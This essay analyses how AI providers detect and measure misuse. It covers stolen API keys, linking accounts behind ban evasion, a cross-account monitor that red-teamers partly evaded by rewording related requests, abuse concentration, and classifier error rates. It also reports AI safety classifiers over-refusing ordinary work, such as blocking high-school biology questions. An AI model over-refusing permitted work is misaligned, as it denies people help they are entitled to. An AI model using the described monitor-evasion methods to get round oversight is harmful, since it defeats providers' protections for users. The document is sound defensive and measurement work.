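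Credentials can be stolen without a break-in. One of the suspected affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In an earlier case, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customer credentials from public sources and used them to reach AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the group's tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made images with them, many of which were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

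Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and sued in December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seizure seems to have hurt the group, whose members began blaming one another, with some writing to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others.

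Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) shows why a provider can't rely on harmful content to reveal a stolen key. It describes three users of the stolen access who did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so their prompts would not have triggered a content filter. To find them, Microsoft would have had to notice that the requests did not fit the customer who owned the key.

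The complaint also describes Azure OpenAI as a restricted service, where customers must meet eligibility criteria and only approved ones get full control over the content filters. Someone who steals an approved customer's key may therefore also get that customer's permissions. According to the complaint, one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and two others had software for reaching several companies' AI services, so revoking every stolen Azure key would still have left them with other services to use.

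### Linking accounts to each other

If a provider can tell that a new account belongs to someone it has banned, it can act before the abuse starts again. The most useful signals are payment details, timing, network addresses, request metadata (technical details sent with a request, such as the software used) and repeated prompt structure. Anthropic used all five in its February investigation. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic used metadata to identify individual DeepSeek researchers, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

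Prompt structure was especially useful for finding the copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might write that once, but when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting training data.

Every one of these signals can also join customers who have nothing to do with each other.

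| Signal | What can connect accounts with one owner | Who else it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card or billing address | Departments of one university, or clients of an agency that pays their bills |
| Timing | Activity that starts, stops or switches model together | Companies whose scheduled jobs all run at midnight |
| Network address | Logins from the same address or proxy | People in one office, on one VPN or behind one mobile carrier |
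| Request metadata | The same unusual software or settings | Everyone who uses the same coding tool |
| Prompt structure | Many variations on one template | Students with the same assignment, or users of a popular agent framework |

Small error rates become a serious problem when a provider compares every account with every other. Suppose a signal wrongly matches one pair of unrelated accounts in a million. Two million accounts make about two trillion pairs, so the signal creates about two million false links, and the average account has two of them. If the provider also treats links of links as one group, and the false links are scattered at random, about 80 percent of accounts would end up in a single group.

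Requiring two signals to agree greatly reduces false links, as long as their errors are independent. If each signal wrongly matches one pair of accounts in a million, both will wrongly match about one pair in a trillion, which leaves two false links in the whole system.

Shared signals can make a reseller's customers look like one actor. Their requests may come from the same network address, through the same software, on accounts that the reseller paid for with the same card. Together, these signals establish only that one reseller is involved. A provider that treats the group as one actor may ban a dozen harmless customers for what another did, or add their traffic to its estimate of that person's activity. The accounts that carried requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi are similarly hard to attribute, because a link to the proxy network does not establish which company sent a given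 request.

Honest resellers can reduce the problem by attaching an identifier to each end customer's requests, as Anthropic's API allows. The biology relay had no reason to do so. Its operator logged in through proxies also used by a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The shared proxies are decent evidence against the operator but much weaker evidence about the person who wrote the grant application.

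A provider's response to a suspected link between an account and a barred user should depend on how sure it is. Anthropic can ask holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those who fail to, which gives a wrongly linked customer a way to recover. For suspected copying of a model, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the model's responses to make them less useful as training data. An innocent customer would then get worse answers without knowing why, and would have nothing to appeal.

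The advisory recommends watching for other warning signs that don't depend on links between accounts, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum allowance, or a personal subscription with the throughput of a large company. It also recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators compare what they see, which could expose networks that spread their accounts over several services.

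### A monitor that groups requests by content

A barred user who returns with a new card, a new address and new software may leave none of the usual links to the old account, but may still be working on the same thing. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested defenses that look for misuse across the record of each user's past requests. Those defenses assume that a user keeps the same account or identifier, so rotating accounts defeats them.

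*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does not rely on this assumption. It looks for related requests from any account as they arrive, and works in four steps.

1. **Score.** A language model reads each request together with the conversation so far and gives it a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. Ordinary monitors stop here.
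2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. **Match.** The monitor compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster of earlier conversations. If the closest cluster is similar enough, the request joins it and the average shifts slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
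4. **Escalate.** If the request looks suspicious by itself, or its cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions, a second monitor reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster side by side and decides whether to allow the request.

If e is the embedding of the new request and cⱼ is the average of cluster j, the monitor picks the cluster with the largest product e · cⱼ and checks whether that product exceeds a threshold. To decide whether a cluster has enough evidence, it adds up the cluster's k highest scores and compares the total with another threshold. It also requires at least k earlier conversations above a minimum score.

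Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provider blocks any single request that scores at least 0.8, and sends a cluster of requests to the second monitor when its five highest scores total at least 2. Five requests from five accounts each score 0.45. Each is well below the blocking threshold, but together they total 2.25, so they go to the second monitor. It may find five stages of one attack, or five programmers with similar bugs.

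The clusters mainly save time. Comparing each new request with every earlier conversation would take too long on a busy service, and regrouping all the conversations each time would take even longer. There are far fewer clusters than conversations, so the comparison in step three is quick, and only a small fraction of requests reach the slow second monitor. The delay stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor for about 99 percent of requests and was longer for the rest.

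#### How well it worked

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic by hiding 50 attack tasks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats. They repeated this five times, with new harmless conversations each time. One setting had ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the other had a hundred. The attacks were exercises from security competitions, which the test policy treated as forbidden. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

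| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ordinary monitor matched the 85 percent in the bottom row only at a false-positive rate of 9.01 percent. The cross-account monitor was also faster. Brown and colleagues counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal and compared the 99th percentile, which reflects the slowest detections. At the stricter setting, it was 25.4 steps for the cross-account monitor and 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3 percent of campaigns. An attacker may still be able to do real damage in 25 steps.

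According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage narrows as the number of harmless conversations grows very large. The table shows the task getting harder, but it doesn't directly show the advantage narrowing, because its rows use different false-positive rates. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor could catch around 85 percent of campaigns at a false-positive rate of about 3 percent or less. With a hundred, it needed a rate of 4.3 percent to catch about as many. A real provider may have thousands of harmless conversations or more for each harmful one, well outside the range tested.

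False positives would also cause many wrongful refusals at that scale. One of the test streams held 27,200 harmless conversations, and a false positive rate of 1.47 percent would mean wrongly refusing about 400 of them. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 147,000 wrongful refusals a day. A provider would probably do better to use such a monitor to choose cases for human review, or to decide whom to ask for identification, than to let it refuse requests automatically.

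Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests worded differently could land in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, so Brown and colleagues matched each request to several related clusters. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second monitor only the most suspicious entries. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to get past a safeguard tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, even after they switch accounts.

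The monitor would need changes before it could find copying campaigns. It adds up suspiciousness scores, and a request for careful data analysis would score close to zero however many accounts sent it. Its first step would have to measure something else, such as how often near-identical prompts arrive from supposedly separate customers. Grouping prompts by content can also make unrelated customers look coordinated. For example, hundreds of security teams may ask very similar questions on the same afternoon when a serious software flaw becomes public.

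A provider can only group traffic it can process, so retention rules and customer-held logs also limit this kind of monitoring. A provider also can't see activity on other developers' models, so each developer could see only its own half of Zhipu's campaign. According to Anthropic, Zhipu took answers to security exercises from another American lab's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

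### Measuring how often evasion works

Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges show that evasion happens on a large scale, but not whether its bans are getting more effective. Four measures would help a provider find out.

**Accounts per actor** is the number of accounts a provider has linked to barred actors, divided by the number of separate actors it has identified. A high figure means that banning accounts one at a time won't achieve much. The provider should state the period, because a count of 20,000 could mean accounts all open at once or accounts found over a year, most of them already closed. It also needs a rule for counting accounts in shared proxy networks. If three companies use the same 5,000 accounts, counting them once per company would give 15,000. The figure will be too low if the provider misses links between accounts and barred actors, or too high if it links accounts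 to them by mistake.

**Time from ban to return** is the time between a ban and the same actor's first request through another account. Actors with spare accounts ready may return within minutes. The provider should include actors who have not returned, or the result will look worse than it is. Suppose it bans 100 actors and sees 40 return, half of them within three days. The median for those 40 is three days, but of all 100, 20 percent returned within three days and 60 percent have not returned as far as the provider knows, though some of them may have returned undetected.

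When barred users return quickly, a provider has reason to find the rest of a user's accounts before banning any of them. Anthropic describes doing this with proxy networks by trying to attribute the activity to an organization before acting, instead of banning accounts individually. The abuse continues during the investigation, which may be acceptable when someone is copying a model's coding style but much less so when they are breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

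**The repeat-ban share** is the proportion of bans that the provider later links to an earlier ban. It depends heavily on whether the provider counts accounts or actors. Suppose the provider bans a returning actor's pool of 5,000 accounts, and also 1,000 people with one account each, 50 of whom it had banned before. Counted by account, 5,050 of 6,000 bans are repeats, or 84 percent. Counted by actor, 51 of 1,001 are repeats, or about 5 percent. The first figure reflects the enforcement team's workload, while the second is closer to the chance that a banned person comes back. Either figure may be too low at first for recent bans, since investigators may take months to find a link.

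The provider can estimate how many returns it has missed if it has two separate ways of finding them. Suppose payment records reveal 60 returning actors and prompt patterns reveal 50, with 30 on both lists. The prompt method found half of the actors that the payment method found. If it also finds half of all returning actors, there are about 100 in total:

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different actors, so about 20 more have escaped both. Ecologists use the same technique to count fish in a lake. The estimate assumes that the two detection methods are independent, but they may not be, because someone careful enough to change payment cards is probably careful about prompts as well. In that case, the true number of missed actors is higher.

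**Time to detect a stolen key** starts with the thief's first request and ends when the provider or the customer notices the theft. The provider should record separately how long it then takes to revoke the key. In the ShinyHunters case, the attacker had about three weeks. A discovery date, such as Microsoft's in late July 2024, gives only the end of the interval, so someone has to search the logs for the start. Thefts that nobody has noticed yet are missing from the figure, which makes the average too short.

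Providers can detect theft sooner by comparing each key's activity with its own past, including its usual locations, hours, models and kinds of work. But a company that opens an office in Singapore or launches a new product will also trigger an alert. These alerts are usually easy to check, because the provider can ask the customer whether the new traffic is theirs. A real owner has good reason to answer quickly, particularly if they are paying for the thief's requests.

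## How concentrated abuse is

If ten people cause most of the abuse on a service, the provider can act against them without restricting its other customers. Acting against individuals does little when ten thousand people each cause a small share, so the provider has to tighten the rules for all its customers or tolerate the abuse.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of all abuse that comes from the k largest sources:

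top-k share = abuse by the k largest sources ÷ abuse by all sources

A provider has to decide whether a "source" is an account or a person, and whether to count requests or estimated harm. It also has to choose k. Economists who measure market concentration avoid choosing k by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. Applied to abuse, this gives an effective number of sources. Ten equal sources give ten, but if one of them causes 90 percent of the abuse and the other nine split the rest, the effective number is about 1.2.

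Outsiders can rarely calculate either figure, because they can't see private conversations. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is an exception, since people often use it in public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and looked for sexualized images of real people, made without their apparent consent. A vision model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them.

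| Users who asked Grok for an image | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine most active abusers | 9 | 309 | 20.3% |
| Other repeat abusers | 161 | 548 | 35.9% |
| Users with one case | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Users with no confirmed case | 19,159 | 0 | 0% |

Fewer than 1 percent of these users made 56 percent of the abusive images. Despite this concentration, if X had banned all 839 abusers immediately after their first case, it would have prevented only the other 687 cases, or 45 percent. To prevent the first cases, Grok would have had to refuse the requests.

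Repeat abusers probably account for a larger share of the abuse than measured, because Fontana and colleagues had only a sample of conversations. If a sample includes one conversation in ten, a user with two abusive conversations who appears in it will look like a one-time offender about 95 percent of the time. Some people may also have used several X accounts.

### Counting accounts and counting actors

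How concentrated abuse appears can depend heavily on whether a provider counts accounts or actors. For example, in a hypothetical month, a provider finds 12,000 abusive requests. One company sent 8,000 of them through 400 false accounts, 20 from each. Another 2,000 came through a reseller's single account, 100 from each of 20 customers. The remaining 2,000 came from 200 unconnected people, who each sent ten from a single account.

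| | By account | By actor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | 601 | 221 |
| Share of the largest source | 17% (the reseller's account) | 67% (the company) |
| Share of the top ten | 18% | 74% |
| Effective number of sources | 34 | 2.2 |

A provider that looked only at accounts would start with the reseller and treat 20 different customers as one offender. It would also mistake the company responsible for two-thirds of the abuse for 400 separate minor offenders.

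Anthropic's February figures on the copying of Claude show a similar split. One of the three labs, MiniMax, accounted for about 79 percent of the sum of the three labs' figures, and the effective number of labs was about 1.5. The average of about 670 exchanges per account makes the abuse look more widely spread than it was.

Traffic was also spread unevenly across accounts. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of fraudulent accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and at most about 4 percent of the roughly 24,000 accounts produced a fifth of the traffic.

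Anthropic gives each exchange count as "over" some number, so the counts are lower bounds, and shares calculated from them can be too high or too low. For example, if Moonshot's real total was 5 million and MiniMax's was 13 million, MiniMax's share would drop to 72 percent. The counts also leave out any lab that Anthropic had not yet caught.

The period matters too. In September, Anthropic published newer totals for five labs, but it counted them over different lengths of time.

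| Lab | Exchanges (at least) | Days counted | Share of total | Average per day | Share of daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 92 | 80% | 1.64 million | 55% |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 92 | 12% | 0.25 million | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 | 6% | 0.86 million | 29% |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 | 2% | 0.20 million | 7% |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 | 0.2% | 0.02 million | 1% |

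DeepSeek's total was small, but its daily average was more than half of Alibaba's. The daily averages aren't fully comparable, since DeepSeek's covers two weeks that may have been unusually busy.

The choice of unit can also decide who loses access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer's access to its cyber models when the customer's suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI can suspend just the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organization, so every analyst at a security company could lose access because of one analyst's activity.

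### Why volume is a poor guide to harm

One request can do far more damage than another, so the request counts that providers already keep for billing are a poor measure of abuse. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Anthropic's report also describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Ranking the two cases by request volume would almost certainly put the dating app operation far ahead, regardless of how much damage the break-in did.

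Accounts that generate a lot of content sometimes achieve very little with it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that generated social media comments, one group in large batches. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no engagement. OpenAI therefore rated the operation by how far its content had spread, and put it in a category for activity that stays on one platform.

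The number of accounts can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a malware developer who used only a few ChatGPT accounts to write and debug code for hiding malicious programs and stealing data.

Counting harm directly would be better, but a single estimate can then dominate the result. In a hypothetical group of 100 abusive accounts, 99 each send 1,000 scam messages and cause $1,000 of losses. The last account sends 50 requests and uses the answers in a break-in that costs $1 million. That account makes 0.05 percent of the requests and causes 91 percent of the harm. If the break-in cost $100,000 instead, the account's share of the harm would fall to 50 percent. A provider that publishes a harm-based figure should therefore give a range and say which cases affect it most.

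### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has tried to find a better way to rank misuse than by volume. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail on record to identify the attack techniques, then matched those techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

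Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack with a missing ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they want to identify which cases deserve attention. In their example, a novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. If the novice rates 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.8 for potential impact, multiplying gives zero, while an equally weighted sum gives 57 out of 100. Adding also gives a malware author a score above zero when nobody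 has found a victim yet. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict how much damage it will do.

The average score was 46.8, but the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network) averaged 56.4. No other technique distinguished high-risk accounts from low-risk ones as well. Far more accounts (560) wrote malware, but most of the common techniques appeared about as often among low-risk accounts as among high-risk ones.

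Technical skill and the number of techniques used were weak guides to an attacker's risk, though investigators often use them to judge attackers. Because the risk score includes technical skill, Guru and colleagues removed it from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remainder. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor alone explains only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in scores.

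The highest-scoring case, at 100, shows why. It was an espionage campaign, probably state-sponsored, that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The campaign used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another largely by itself.

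Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study period to 56 percent in the second half, although the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

### What the study can support

The scores can help an investigator decide which case to open first, but they can't show how concentrated harm is. The 54 lateral-movement accounts have 7.8 percent of all the points, barely more than their 6.5 percent share of the accounts. The espionage campaign, which broke into government systems in several countries, has about a quarter of 1 percent. Harm looks evenly spread by this measure mainly because no account can score above 100, however much damage it does.

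The study also can't show how common abuse is. It covers only accounts that were caught, banned and well documented, and includes no ordinary users for comparison. In the second half of 2025 alone, which falls within the study period, Anthropic banned about 1,700 accounts for every one in the study, though for all kinds of violations. Attackers who left few traces, or whose traffic nobody logged, were unlikely to be included.

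Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably. If one group held ten of the 832 accounts, it may count as ten actors.

The rise from 33 to 56 percent is harder to judge. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The odds that an account in the study was medium risk or higher went from about 0.5 to about 1.28. For better detection to explain all of that, Anthropic would have to have become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for six months, but conceivable for a company that was actively looking for such accounts.

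Guru and colleagues also point to changes in what attackers asked for. Requests to list the accounts on a system, which usually come after a break-in, rose by 8.9 percent, while requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12 percent. This fits their view that attackers are using AI more during live intrusions, but the same change would appear if Anthropic got better at noticing them. I think the numbers probably reflect some real increase in risk, but its size is unknown.

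### What providers publish

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the January 2026 edition. The August 2025 and February 2025 editions give figures for the two half-years before that.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
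| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The jump in 2026 doesn't mean eight times as many people abused Claude, because a pool of 5,000 false accounts adds 5,000 to the total. The total also includes accounts banned for breaking Anthropic's terms or its rules on supported countries. Throwaway accounts might explain much of the increase, but their owners would presumably appeal less often than real customers, and the number of appeals per ban hardly changed. To show how concentrated the abuse was, Anthropic would have to publish the number of actors behind the bans and how much abuse each committed.

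OpenAI's threat reports count networks rather than accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. A network is closer to an actor than an account is, but the count doesn't show how large each network was. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. It also covers government data requests but gives no total for bans or appeals.

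OpenAI also publishes content moderation figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, which cover only the EU. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions and can count several actions for one piece of content. Dividing the figures by the number of users would not give a rate of abuse.

The available evidence for Google and Microsoft consists of individual cases, which can't show what share of all abuse on either service came from its largest sources. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 concerns a single network.

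Attackers may also use different AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude to write the conversations and other companies' models to handle images and suggested replies. An actor who spreads work across several providers may therefore look minor to each of them even if its total activity is large.

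### When bans work better than limits on everyone

High concentration favors bans if the provider can recognize the worst actors and keep them out. Suppose it takes d days to detect an actor, who then takes r days to come back after each ban. The actor is shut out for r ÷ (r + d) of the time. If the banned actors were causing a share C of all abuse, and would otherwise have continued at a steady rate, the bans prevent about

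C × r ÷ (r + d)

of the total. The table below assumes that ten actors cause 80 percent of the abuse and that the provider needs ten days to detect each of them.

| Time until a banned actor returns | Share of all abuse prevented |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 72% |
| 10 days | 40% |
| 1 day | 7% |

A stricter limit on every customer might prevent 30 percent of the abuse. Bans would prevent more if the actors stayed away for more than six days. Bans would also spare legitimate customers, so a provider might reasonably prefer them even if they prevented somewhat less abuse.

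The share of time an actor is shut out depends on how long they take to return relative to how long the provider takes to detect them. If an actor returns after one day and the provider catches them a day later, they are shut out half the time, the same as if each step took ten days. A provider that can't slow an actor's return can therefore get the same benefit by detecting them faster.

Alibaba was behind most of the recorded copying, so a lasting ban on that one company could have stopped most of it. But Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready when Anthropic banned the first, so it could return almost immediately. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and use software to switch between accounts, which also makes returning quick and cheap.

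When someone abuses a model through another company's product, that company has to keep them out. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells such companies that blocking a user's identifier works only if they also prevent the user from opening a new account. Otherwise the person comes back under a new identifier, and their next offense looks to OpenAI like a first one.

Bans also do little against harm that happens quickly. Copying a model takes weeks, so a ban halfway through prevents much of the damage. But an intruder who needs three hours to take over a company's cloud systems will have finished long before a ten-day investigation ends. Even if a single actor were behind every such attack, the provider would still need to block the dangerous requests as they arrived.

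A provider can also apply stricter limits only to new accounts, which returning abusers depend on. Established customers would be unaffected, but honest newcomers would have to wait or prove who they are. The limits would not stop an attacker using a key stolen from an established customer.

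## How to tell whether denials are correct

A provider that blocks dangerous requests as they arrive will also stop some people doing ordinary work. Three rates describe how often a provider gets this wrong:

precision = right denials ÷ all denials

false-denial rate = false denials ÷ all legitimate requests

missed-abuse rate = harmful requests served ÷ all harmful requests

Precision and the false-denial rate both depend on the number of mistaken blocks, but they can make the same classifier look very different. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 0.1 percent of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 90 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the legitimate ones.

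| | Blocked | Served | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the classifier's 20,880 blocks were correct, a precision of about 4 percent. It stopped about 22 legitimate requests for each harmful one, even though it denied only 2 percent of legitimate requests and missed only 10 percent of harmful ones. Precision was low because only 1,000 of the 1 million requests were harmful.

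Precision is low because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly denying even a small share of legitimate requests produces many false denials. The same classifier has much higher precision where abuse is more common.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 83% |

A provider can raise precision without improving the classifier by applying it only to riskier traffic. The provider also can't assume that a precision figure from one group of customers holds for another.

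A block can be justified even when precision is low. If the harmful requests could help someone build a biological weapon, interrupting 22 other people for each one stopped may be reasonable, especially if those people still get an answer from a weaker model. But the number of legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one rises steeply as the provider tries to catch the last few cases. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 95 percent of harmful requests instead of 90, and raises the false-denial rate from 2 to 5 percent. The change stops 50 more harmful requests and 29,970 more legitimate ones, or about 600 for each. The average over all blocks would be only 53 to one, so a provider that looks at the average will underestimate how many legitimate requests the stricter threshold blocks for each additional harmful one.

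### Deciding which denials were right

Before a provider can calculate any of these rates, someone has to label requests according to a written standard. Anthropic has published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should and should not block, which could serve as that standard.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, tampering with logs | Block |
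| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

Blocks in the third row, the low-risk one, are hard to score. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls these a "safety margin". Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 blocked requests and puts 300 in the top two rows, 400 in the low-risk row and 300 in the benign row. Precision is 70 percent if the low-risk blocks count as correct, and 30 percent if they don't. A provider that publishes a precision figure should say whether it counted low-risk blocks as correct.

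### Estimating the rates

The most direct method is to read a random sample of blocked requests. In the million-request example, a sample of 500 would contain about 22 harmful requests, enough to estimate precision at between roughly 2.5 and 6 percent.

Finding missed abuse requires reading far more requests. Only 100 of the 979,120 served requests are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 90 percent of the time. Concentrating on requests that the classifier nearly blocked works better. If the 1 percent of served requests with the highest scores contain 80 of the 100 misses, a sample of 1,000 from that group will contain about eight, which the provider can use to estimate the total for the group. But this method will rarely find the other 20, which the classifier gave low scores, perhaps because someone had learned to fool it.

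Reviewers make mistakes too. A random sample of 1,000 served requests probably contains no abuse, but reviewers who wrongly label 2 percent of legitimate requests as harmful will report about 20 cases of missed abuse in it. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label. Neither reviewer should know whether the classifier blocked the request, since that could influence their judgment. For dual-use requests, reviewers may be no better than the classifier at judging harm from the text alone.

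Retention rules also limit what a provider can measure. A provider that keeps only flagged traffic can sample blocked requests to estimate what share were blocked correctly, but it can't search the requests it served for abuse it missed.

Another method is to keep a test set of requests known to be legitimate, such as past work from hospitals and security teams, and count how many the classifier blocks. This gives a false-denial rate for that kind of work, and the provider can repeat the test after every change. The measured rate will be too low if engineers have tuned the classifier on the same examples. Short test questions also miss some causes of blocks in practice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can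 trigger a block.

A set of harmful requests can test for missed abuse in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an outside partner's test in which Fable 5 did not comply with any single-turn requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing exploits or evading defenses. Adding any of 30 public jailbreak techniques made no difference. But real attackers can spread a task over many turns or invent new techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress in a brief period of testing toward a universal jailbreak, which would make the model respond as if it had no safeguards.

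Appeals are easier to collect, but the users who appeal aren't a random sample. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about 11 percent of the account bans that users appealed, but only 0.4 percent of all bans. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so 11 percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of all bans that were wrong. But some wrongly banned users leave without appealing, so 0.4 percent is probably too low. If only one in ten wrongly banned users won an appeal, nearly 4 percent of all bans were wrong.

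Blocks on single requests probably lead to even fewer appeals, because rewording a question is usually quicker than filling in a form.

### Why "under 5 percent of sessions" is not an error rate

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In the company's apps, flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. The reported rate includes both correct and false denials, so it doesn't show how often denials were wrong. It is also a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, a 5 percent session rate would mean that the classifiers blocked about one request in 400.

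The average also includes people who never ask about biology or security. If 4 percent of sessions concerned those subjects and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall rate would still be under 5 percent. *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by the security company CovertSwarm, makes this objection, saying that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job".

If biologists stop using Fable because of the interruptions, their interrupted sessions disappear from the data and the average fallback rate drops, even though the classifier is no more accurate than before.

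### What outside tests found

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* came closer to measuring false denials, though its test was small. It gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
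| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36 percent), including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered them all. The rates for individual subjects are rough, since even 15 blocks out of 15 could come from a true block rate of around 80 percent. Still, the classifiers clearly weren't separating schoolwork from dangerous research.

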